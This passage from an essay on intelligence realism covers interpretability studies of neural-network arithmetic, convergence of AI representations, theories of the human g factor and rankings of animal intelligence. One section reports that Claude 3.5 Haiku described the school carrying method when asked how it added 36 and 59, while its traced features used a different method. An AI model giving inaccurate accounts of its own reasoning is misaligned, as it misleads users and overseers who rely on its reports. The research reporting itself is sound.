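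Researchers can inspect every number in a network and still disagree about which algorithm it uses. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team proposed a single algorithm for a family of problems that includes modular addition and reordering lists. A second team trained networks on reordering lists under the same conditions and concluded that the networks used a different method. Even when researchers agree on the numbers, they have to decide which patterns in them count as the algorithm.

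### How a language model adds 36 and 59

These networks learned only modular addition. A language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text, so there is less reason to expect a tidy solution. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model out of "features" that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They followed the connections between features, then tested many of the resulting explanations by changing features in the original model.

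The model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other found only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no sign of this method in the features that had produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate. People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong too. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs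 of stockings, but none mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it.

Oldenburg and colleagues use arithmetic to illustrate the dispute between realism and pluralism. Their pluralist doubts that a language model is "doing arithmetic" in any sense comparable to what a person does, and suspects that we apply the word to statistical pattern matching because the outputs are the same. The tracing lets us check whether the model and a person have more in common than their outputs.

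The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time ending in 6. If the model had only memorised strings such as "36 + 59 = 95", we would not expect it to use the same component in all these places.

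This is good evidence that the model adds, in the sense that its internal steps correspond to facts about addition and changing a step changes the answer accordingly. Calling the process pattern matching doesn't count against this, since children also memorise which digit 6 + 9 ends in. But the model doesn't use the school method, which works for numbers of any length if the person keeps track of the digits, whereas the model's method fails if its estimate is off by more than about five. The two methods can produce the same mistake. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85, and so would the model if it estimated the sum at 89. An answer of 105 would better distinguish the two methods, because forgetting to carry never makes a sum too large.

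So the pluralist is right that different algorithms can share a name, but wrong that only the outputs coincide. Pluralists can also point to the mismatch between the model's answer and its explanation, which suggests that adding and describing addition are separate skills even within a single system.

The route for last digits is addition on a ten-hour clock, and some evidence suggests that language models use circles for it. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a part of a language model that solves several such sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes that the answer leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. A summary by IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes work at MIT which found that models arrange numbers in helices and rotate them to add. A helix is a circle when seen from one end and a line from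 the side, so it can record both a number's last digit and its rough size. It isn't clear whether rotating a helix and looking up digits in a table are different algorithms or two descriptions of the same one.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. They also caution that their substitute model is imperfect and that the routes they traced may be only part of what the original model does.

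### Whether networks form the same picture of the world

Nobody can trace a whole model in this way, so researchers comparing many large networks look for something easier to measure. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared networks' representations, the lists of numbers a network produces for each picture or piece of text. They argue that as networks improve, the networks' representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

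The numbers in two networks' lists mean different things, so we can't compare them directly, but we can compare which items each network represents as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the item scores 0.3. The average score over all items would be about 0.01 for unrelated networks.

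Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models that varied in design, training method and data, and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike.

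"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. It also proves that certain idealised learners would end up with the same measure of similarity. The proof assumes that every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events, which pictures and captions don't. A caption rarely describes every leaf on a tree, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech.

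### What happened in larger tests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores. With some measures, longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffled data would produce.

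After this correction, the evidence that networks converge in how they arrange items overall became much weaker. On one standard measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. They see this as refining the hypothesis.

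Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree closely even about neighbours. In a set of 1,024 items, the closest match to a picture of a car may simply be the only other car. With a million items, a vision model's closest match might be a car seen from the same angle, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets.

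A score of 0.008 is still far above chance in a set of that size, and agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They reply that two identical representations would agree at every scale. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the local agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction may be only agreement about broad categories.

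Poor captions don't seem to explain the gap. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write longer captions. Agreement increased until the captions reached about 100 to 250 words, then changed little. Even with long captions, agreement on the full ordering of similarities was only 51% to 58% of that between two good vision models, compared with 83% to 92% on a measure dominated by broad categories. The finer differences are unlikely to be noise, because language models agree closely with one another about them, and so do vision models.

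The trend with ability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models didn't continue the rise that Huh and colleagues had reported. The rise partly continued when they used two easier measures of language ability. The study compared the language models with only one family of vision models, so scaling up both kinds of model together might still give a different result.

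### Shared data and shared designs

The networks' agreement about broad categories could come from reality itself, but it could also come from overlapping training data. Most of these networks learned from the internet, where people photograph the things they write about. A language model and a vision model could both treat cats and dogs as similar because people post about both as pets. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping data would lead us to expect this kind of agreement.

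The networks also resemble one another in design. Most recent ones are transformers, and nearly all learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for systems that think like people, and that methods succeed partly because they suit the available chips. The variety among their 78 vision models makes it less likely that a single design fully explains the convergence, but those models learned mostly from pictures that people chose to take. A better test would compare networks with different designs, trained on data that people hadn't selected or described, such as recordings from sensors carried by animals.

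Networks trained on modular addition also share their data, but this is less of a problem because every correct addition table for a 59-hour clock is the same. Any regularity the networks learn therefore belongs to the arithmetic itself. With pictures and captions, we can't easily separate regularities in the world from regularities in what people find worth recording.

Even networks with very similar representations may not represent the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern appears in a network for every picture of a horse and for some pictures of cows in poor light. The pattern might represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow in poor light" and be right every time. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't tell us which. The paper suggests examining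 how networks use their representations in tasks.

### A shared picture and a shared way of thinking

How a network uses its representations matters even more to the realist, whose claim is about a process. Two drivers with identical maps can plan their routes differently, one by checking every road and the other by heading roughly north. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar difference between the clock and pizza networks, which both place numbers on circles but combine them differently. The reverse also seems to happen, since Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behaved alike although their representations didn't match.

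So even if the Platonic hypothesis were true, realists would still need evidence that the networks do the same things with their shared picture of the world. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. They think a program that predicts protein shapes might have little in common with one that steers a car.

The networks in these studies learn in similar ways because engineers chose gradient descent for them. This weakens a possible realist answer, that the shared process is learning and that we should expect convergence if every good learner works in essentially the same way. To support realism, researchers would have to find the same process in systems that nobody had built to share it.

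## What the general factor in human test scores shows

Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This finding has held up for more than a century, even for tests that look unrelated, such as defining words and imagining how a shape looks when rotated. Correlation measures how closely two scores are related, on a scale where 0 means that knowing one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. Practically all correlations between mental tests are positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold.

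### From a table of correlations to one factor

Spearman's original table gave the correlations between six measures of children's performance at school. He supposed that each score has two parts, one that depends on g and one specific to that test. A test's "loading" is its correlation with g. If two tests share only g, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the whole table. For Spearman's data, these loadings include 0.958 for classics, 0.803 for English, 0.750 for mathematics and 0.646 for music.

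| Pair | Actual correlation | Product of loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and English | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Classics and mathematics | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Classics and music | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| English and mathematics | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| English and music | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics and music | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, which is 92% for classics and 42% for music. According to *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016), g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the total variation in people's scores on large and varied sets of tests. Much of the rest comes from narrower factors. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, so modern models put several group factors between g and the individual tests.

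A simpler method is to calculate the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. If every pair of n tests has correlation r, this component accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variation.

Kovacs and Conway point out that a table with only positive correlations always yields a general factor (g), mathematically. Finding g is therefore not a separate discovery from the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among test scores. But the correlations didn't have to be positive. For example, children who spent their time on music might have fallen behind in mathematics. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general factors also appear in mice and in AI models.

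### The case for a common cause

For a realist, the obvious explanation is that all the tests draw on one thing, and some people have more of it. Spearman suggested that this thing was mental energy. Jensen denied that g was a mental process like learning or memory, and suggested instead that it was the speed of mental operations, which would make it more like a computer's clock speed than one of its programs.

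No candidate has come close to explaining the whole factor. Kovacs and Conway describe the condition of white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, as promising, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in g. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about 0.4 among adults, which corresponds to about 16% of the variation.

The best evidence for the realist is that very different collections of tests yield the same general factor, g. If g changed with the choice of tests, it would be an accident of test design. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, checked this with 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their spouses and relatives. The participants took three batteries totalling 42 tests, which ranged from spelling to reassembling cut-up pictures. Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the three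 factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

Some earlier evidence of this kind was almost worthless. Researchers had extracted g from the same tests by different methods and found that the results agreed, but any two sums of many positively correlated scores agree closely if all the weights are positive. Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different tests, although all three batteries aimed to cover a wide range of abilities and included vocabulary and arithmetic. *Still just 1 g* (2008), a replication with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, reported correlations of at least 0.95 between the batteries' g factors, except for those involving a battery of four similar reasoning tasks. The lowest was 0.77, so a narrow enough battery gives a somewhat different factor.

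Agreement between factors also doesn't guarantee that a person will get the same IQ on every test. Odermatt, Schweizer and Grob note that comparisons of different batteries have found only limited agreement between an individual's scores. If two IQ tests correlate at 0.8, a person's two scores will differ by seven or eight points on average.

### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general factor can appear even if there is no general ability. In his later theory, the mind contains many independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

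Suppose test performance depends on 100 elements, and people who are good at one are no more likely to be good at any other. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on those 50. Two tests will share about 25 elements, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. With ten such tests, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or about 55%, of the variation. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a general factor at least as large as the one usually found in human test scores.

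The model can also produce loadings of different sizes. If one test draws on a fraction p of the elements and another on a fraction q, their expected correlation is √(p × q). For example, a test that uses 80% of the elements and one that uses 20% will correlate at about 0.4. Since √(p × q) equals √p × √q, the table of correlations has exactly the form that Spearman's theory requires, and each test's loading is the square root of the fraction of elements it uses.

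Thomson's model also accounts for Johnson and colleagues' result. Two tests from different batteries share as many elements, on average, as two from the same battery, so they also correlate at about 0.5, and the general factors from the two batteries correlate almost perfectly. The agreement between batteries is good evidence that g is more than an accident of test design, but it doesn't show that g is a single thing.

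Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson built generality into his model. An element that can contribute to any test is already a small general ability, so Thomson replaced one g with a hundred smaller ones. Thomson also never explained how a mind would select the right elements for a problem or combine them. I think Tredoux is right that the elements have to be general, in the sense that many different tasks use them. This is a problem for pluralists who think each process belongs to one context. But it doesn't help the realist much, because a hundred unrelated elements don't become one ability when many tasks share them. Two people with the same total could be strong in quite different elements.

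*Measuring mental capacity*, which compares modern versions of the two models, concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online notebook entry, suggests a possible way to tell them apart. In a one-factor model, people with the same g have the same expected score on any given test, whereas in Thomson's model their expected scores can differ. But real scores are noisy, and each test may also depend on factors specific to it, so it isn't clear that this would work in practice.

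### Abilities that help one another grow

Mutualism, the theory behind the comparison of g to the Dow Jones, doesn't need shared elements. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) introduced it with an analogy to lakes. If some lakes have clearer water, more fish and more plants than others, a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality. Biologists would expect the parts of each lake to affect one another, rather than look for a single substance that good lakes have more of.

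A better memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In the model, genes and environment set a limit for each ability, but help from the others lets it grow beyond that limit. The main simulation has 16 abilities, and each settles at its own limit plus 5% of the combined levels of the other 15. If every limit is 3, every ability ends up at 12, because 12 = 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12. If one limit is 4 instead, that ability rises to about 13.1, and the others also rise slightly, to about 12.2 each.

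Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose limits were completely uncorrelated. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and one factor fitted them well. When the helping effects were stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the simulation produced four group factors with a general factor above them, as in real data. The model also explains why test scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18. At first, each ability depends on its starting level, and the limits and helping effects matter only later.

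### A shared bottleneck

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's theory but much less random. They suggest that almost every test needs some "executive" processes, which keep a goal in mind, update information and block out distractions, as well as more specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones. In their view, tests correlate mainly because they share the executive processes.

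These processes act as a bottleneck, because being good with words can't make up for losing track of the task. In the theory's formula, someone's chance of solving a problem is the product of their chances of getting through each part. Suppose two people have a 90% and a 60% chance of handling the verbal part of a question. If both have a 95% chance of meeting its executive demands, their overall chances are about 86% and 57%. If both have only a 30% chance, their overall chances are 27% and 18%. The gap shrinks from almost 30 percentage points to 9, so differences in specific abilities matter less. This would explain why g accounts for more of the variation among people with low scores than among people with high ones, a finding that goes back to Spearman.

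Experiments by John Duncan and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck. People watched two streams of letters and digits, read out the letters on one side, and had to follow a signal telling them which side to watch next. Almost everyone who scored below 85 on a test of abstract reasoning ignored the signal, and hardly anyone who scored above 100 did. Those who ignored it could still repeat the instruction correctly afterwards.

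Kovacs and Conway argue that executive control is several processes, because different tests of executive function often correlate only weakly with one another. This is their reply to a realist who might say that executive control is general intelligence under another name. Their theory is still closer to realism than Thomson's, since a fairly small group of processes would affect performance on almost everything.

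### What could separate the explanations

The four accounts differ about what should happen when something changes inside a person.

| Account | After damage to one part of the brain | After one ability improves |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cause | Every score falls, if the damage affects the cause | Others improve only if the cause has changed too |
| Thomson's sampling | Many scores fall a little | Tests that use the same elements improve |
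| Mutualism | One score can fall alone, at least at first | Others gradually improve |
| Process overlap | Most scores fall if the damage affects executive processes | Others improve mainly if executive processes did |

Some brain injuries can impair spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, and others do the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with a single process that people use for every test, or with Thomson's random elements. It is less of a problem for Jensen, because local damage could still destroy one ability and spare the others if g is a property of neurons throughout the brain, such as their speed.

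The Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, was uneven across tests. On Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, scores rose by as much as 15 points per generation. Kovacs and Conway put the gain in vocabulary and mental arithmetic at two or three points in half a century. If a single quantity had increased, vocabulary should have improved much more, since it usually loads highly on the general factor, g. Some defenders of g reply that the gains are unrelated to g.

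Studies that follow people over time test mutualism more directly. In one study comparing the theories, people with larger vocabularies made greater gains in abstract reasoning, and people who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern and a simple common-cause theory doesn't, although an unmeasured advantage such as good schooling might also produce it. An experiment that improved one ability and tracked the others for years would be more convincing. Training usually has weak effects beyond the skill that people practise, but this doesn't rule out mutualism, which needs only weak effects between abilities.

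Gilles Gignac has objected that g is stable from about the age of three, whereas mutualism seems to require correlations that grow during childhood. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, say that a later rebuttal shows that his main premise is wrong. They also think that a common cause, sampling and mutualism may all be partly true as explanations. That seems likely to me. The evidence counts most against the idea that people use one general process on every test, and much less against some shared biological influence on many processes.

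### A cause or an index

Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the issue by comparing thermometers with economic indexes. Factor analysis of readings from several poor thermometers in different places will find one factor, which is temperature. Heating the air changes all the readings. An economic index, by contrast, changes only when the numbers that go into it change.

Spearman treated g as a real cause of test scores, while on the mutualist view it is an index that summarizes them. In process overlap theory, g is also an index, but narrower factors such as verbal ability may be real causes of scores. Kovacs and Conway (2019) say that a general factor gives an "illusion of explanation" when it only restates the correlations. If g is an index, "She is good at both tests because she has high g" means little more than that she tends to do well on tests, even though it sounds like a causal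 explanation.

The mathematics can't show whether g causes test scores or is only an index of them. A principal component is a weighted sum of scores, so it is an index by construction. Borsboom (2006) argues that personality traits can cause answers on a questionnaire only if they are something more than components. The fact that g predicts success at school and work doesn't show that it is a cause either, since an index can be an excellent predictor.

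### Whether a test measures the same thing in two groups

Before we compare groups on either kind of number, we have to check for measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Roughly, people with the same ability should have the same expected score, whatever their group.

Suppose a person's expected vocabulary score is 10 + 2 × verbal ability in one group. In a second group it is 7 + 2 × verbal ability, because the test uses words that people in that group rarely hear. Someone with an ability of 5 would be expected to score 20 in the first group and 17 in the second. If the groups have the same average ability, their average scores will still differ by three points. If the multiplier differed as well, the same score gap between two members of a group would reflect a larger ability gap in one group than in the other.

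A high correlation between the test and other tests within each group wouldn't reveal the three points, because adding a constant to everyone's score doesn't change correlations. Researchers therefore have to compare the whole measurement model across groups, including these constants. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues did this for several generations of test-takers and found that invariance failed. The Flynn effect therefore can't simply be a rise in the same factor that separates people within a generation. If invariance can fail between human generations, we can't assume it holds between systems that differ more.

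### Differences between people and processes within one person

Even a test that passed this check everywhere would not show how any one person thinks. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden asked what it would mean for Einstein's intelligence to cause his answers on an IQ test. The usual model implies that someone with a lower position on the factor would probably have scored lower. This compares Einstein with other people but does not explain how he arrived at an answer, and Borsboom and colleagues argue that even a thousand successful replications of the model wouldn't change that.

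For example, suppose 70% of people at a certain level of g answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might know the answer and always get it right while the others never would. The model fits both cases equally well, although the mental processes within individuals are different in each case.

Height is different, because we know that changes within a person have the same effects as differences between people. A short person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown this for g. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a factor is a cause at all, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences*, credits this argument with showing how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

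The general factor, g, describes differences between people rather than the processes within them, which weakens its link to intelligence realism. Kovacs and Conway note that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no g. A large g is not evidence of a universal learning process, because poor nutrition in childhood might make scores correlate by slightly damaging many separate processes. Finding no g would not be evidence against a universal process either, because factor analysis detects only what varies, and a process that worked equally well in everyone would leave no trace in the correlations.

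### How Gardner's intelligences fared

The positive manifold counts against theories that human abilities vary independently. Louis Thurstone proposed separate "primary mental abilities" in 1938 but later had to accept that they were correlated. Gardner's theory, which describes the intelligences as relatively autonomous, faced a similar problem.

In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, spatial ability, knowledge of nature and understanding other people all loaded substantially on one general factor. Tests of music, bodily skill and self-knowledge had lower loadings. Gardner objected that many of the tests relied on language and logic even when they were meant to measure something else. The objection is reasonable for a written test of social understanding, but it doesn't supply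 the independent scores that would support his theory.

The exceptions are also a problem for Gardner, because bodily skill and musical talent are the abilities that critics are least willing to call intelligence. But correlated abilities can still be distinct, just as height and weight are. In van der Maas and colleagues' simulations, distinct abilities become correlated because they strengthen one another, and abilities in different groups become nearly independent if the effects between groups are weak enough. The data refute Gardner's theory if it requires unrelated intelligences, but not if it requires only distinct ones.

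### What kind of kind it is

Serpico asked in 2018 whether intelligence is a natural kind, and the competing explanations of g lead to different answers. If one biological cause produced all the correlations, intelligence would be a good candidate for a natural kind, as a disease is when one virus causes all its symptoms. If Thomson was right, people with the same score may have little else in common, like Serpico's two people with the same low IQ.

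Mutualism is harder to classify. Some philosophers, following Richard Boyd, count a cluster of properties as a natural kind if something makes them tend to occur together, even if they have no single essence. Biological species are the standard example. Memory, language and reasoning might form such a cluster if each helps the others grow. Human intelligence would then be a real kind made up of many processes. But the cluster would depend on how children develop, so we couldn't assume that it exists in a system that acquires its abilities differently.

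## Ranking animal species by intelligence

Comparative psychologists used to place animals on a ladder, with fish near the bottom, rats and monkeys higher up, and humans at the top. In the 1960s the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman gave learning problems to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, and classed their behaviour as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike when learning about places and fishlike when learning about appearances. Bitterman said such results occur "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

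William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that there is no ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, on which to rank species. Macphail (1987) summarises and accepts their argument in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. The idea of the ladder goes back to Aristotle, and Darwin's theory replaced it with a tree. All living species are at the tips of the branches, so none is higher than another. Rats did not descend from goldfish, and the two lines have been evolving for equally long since they split. Testing goldfish, turtles, pigeons and rats therefore can't retrace the steps by which intelligence evolved.

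This argument is about ancestry, so we can still rank living animals by what they can do, just as we can rank them by running speed without supposing that cheetahs descend from horses. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defends "grades", levels of organisation that species can share without being close relatives. Greenberg puts primates on three levels: those without language, apes that have learned some, and humans. But any scale based on language will put humans first. Macphail adds that we could learn about evolution from grades only if intelligence had developed in the same order in every lineage. If two species' problem-solving abilities evolved in different ways, calling one species more advanced would mean only that it can solve more problems.

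### Macphail's null hypothesis

Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, went much further than Hodos and Campbell. In 1982 he reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded that none had shown a difference in intelligence between non-human species. He proposed accepting the null hypothesis that there are no such differences in kind or degree, which would make goldfish, pigeons and chimpanzees equally intelligent. People are the exception, and Macphail attributed their advantage to an inborn capacity for language, which helps with almost every other problem.

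Species often perform differently in tests. Macphail attributed these differences to "contextual variables", Bitterman's term for causes of success or failure other than intelligence. One species may care less about the reward, see the stimuli less clearly, or lack the hands to work the apparatus. Experimenters can't equalise these variables, because it makes no sense to say that a goldfish is exactly as hungry as a rat. Bitterman's remedy was "systematic variation". The experimenter repeats the test at many levels of hunger, with different stimuli and so on, and infers a difference in intelligence only if one species keeps failing.

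One of Bitterman's own claims shows why this caution matters. Rats that had run down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed abruptly when the reward fell to 16, and became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. They seemed disappointed. Goldfish that had swum for 40 worms didn't slow down when the reward fell to 4. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and fish don't.

But rats don't react this way either when they are tested in an alley and the reward changes from a strong sugar solution to a weak one. Bitterman also later found that goldfish can link one stimulus with another, which he had thought they couldn't do. The fish first saw, for instance, a horizontal line on a red target and a vertical line on a green one. If they then learned to choose plain red over plain green, they were quicker to learn to choose horizontal over vertical than vertical over horizontal.

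Something similar happened with pigeons in the radial maze, where several arms lead out from a centre and the animal has to avoid returning to arms it has already emptied of food. In 1981 one team reported that pigeons did worse than rats and blamed poor memory for places. In 1985 another team made small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the first team's rats.

Macphail also supported his view by pointing out that the same learning phenomena appear in animals with very different habitats and ancestors. In every habitat some events cause others, and an animal that associates a cause with its effect can predict what will happen next, so one mechanism for forming associations could serve all vertebrates. Macphail agreed with realists that very different animals share a process and that researchers can compare them experimentally, but he expected all non-human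 vertebrates to rank equally.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to refute

A chimpanzee's success on a task shows that chimpanzees are more intelligent than pigeons only if pigeons fail a version of the task that suits them. Macphail required a series of such failures under varied conditions, and there is always another condition to try. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas calls this requirement unfair because failures are hard to publish. Patient experimenters also keep finding successes. For example, in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis*, Delius reports that pigeons can learn to apply a concept of sameness or oddity if the circumstances are right.

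Macphail also discounted differences in a single kind of learning. If a songbird and another bird did equally well in a long series of laboratory tests, but only the songbird could learn songs, he would conclude that song learning has nothing to do with general capacity. This is reasonable if we want to measure something general, but it means that no special skill can count against the hypothesis. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none, since experiments with a few animals of each species can easily miss a modest one.

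Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, keep half of Macphail's hypothesis. They find no differences in kind among non-human vertebrates, but think that species differ in how far an experimenter has to allow for contextual variables. On this view, if a pigeon needs a specially designed procedure to learn what a monkey learns in an ordinary one, the pigeon is less intelligent. But psychologists designed many of the ordinary procedures for animals with good eyesight and hands. If the standard test used echoes, the monkey would need the special procedure and a bat wouldn't. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, rejects more of Macphail's view, arguing that species do differ in intelligence and that some intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on association alone.

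Comparing close relatives reduces the problem, because they have similar bodies and senses. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested Sumatran and Bornean orang-utans in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems. They were also more cautious and explored less roughly, so temperament may explain some of the difference.

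Temperament varies widely among birds too. In 2025 the ManyBirds project, an international collaboration, reported how birds of 136 species reacted to an unfamiliar object beside their food. Migratory species and species with specialised diets tended to be warier, so any test with strange apparatus would put them at a disadvantage, whatever their intelligence.

### Ranking primates by laboratory tests

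If one kind of animal does better in many different tests, a single contextual variable is unlikely to explain it. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, applied this idea to primates, most of which have good eyesight and capable hands. They gathered published experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques). The experiments used 30 procedures of nine types. In some, the animal had to work food off a bent wire or pull the one string attached to food. In others, it had to pick the odd one out, remember where food was hidden, or change its choice when the reward moved from one object to the other.

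Deaner and colleagues ranked the genera within each procedure and then fitted a model in which a genus's performance is

Z = θ + η + ε

Here θ is the general ability of the genus, η is any extra strength or weakness it has in that type of test, and ε is random error. General ability alone correctly predicted which genus did better in 194 of 229 comparisons (84.7%), and the full model predicted exactly as many. If primate genera had separate specialities, adding η should have improved the predictions. Great apes did significantly better than every other group.

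Weak eyesight or clumsy hands can't easily explain most of these results, because in many procedures nearly all the animals mastered the basic task, such as uncovering a food well. Their performance differed only when the experimenters made the task harder, for example by lengthening a delay.

The figure of 84.7% overstates the model's accuracy, however, because Deaner and colleagues estimated the abilities from the same comparisons that the model then predicted. They also considered only types of test in which primates were known to differ, so the result doesn't show how often primates perform equally well. Some samples were tiny. One memory study included just one orang-utan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. All the tests were visual and none was social.

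In one procedure, macaques beat all three genera of great apes. Deaner and colleagues point to a contextual variable. The objects were in clear plastic containers, which later research found very distracting for some species. Distraction may explain this result, but Macphail would ask whether similar distractions also explain some of the results that fit the model.

Deaner and colleagues call the idea of ranking animals on a single scale of intelligence "flawed", even though they think some primates have better general abilities than others. They can't tell from their model whether the apes' general advantage comes from one superior process or from several separate abilities that tended to evolve together.

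### Counting clever behaviour in the wild

Laboratory tests can favour some species, so Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used reports of natural behaviour instead. They searched more than 4,000 articles for cases of primates inventing something, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food, and took cases of deception from an existing collection. They then adjusted the counts for the number of articles published about each species.

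Across 62 species, the five counts correlated at about 0.6 on average, and the first principal component accounted for 65% of the variation. Species' scores also correlated at 0.6 with an index of laboratory test performance from Deaner and colleagues.

Closely related species often resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so they are not independent evidence. When Reader and colleagues allowed for this, the component still accounted for 53% of the variation. They also got similar results when they excluded the great apes.

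The scores don't match the old ladder. Apes scored highest, but lemurs and their relatives didn't score significantly lower than monkeys. High scores also seem to have evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

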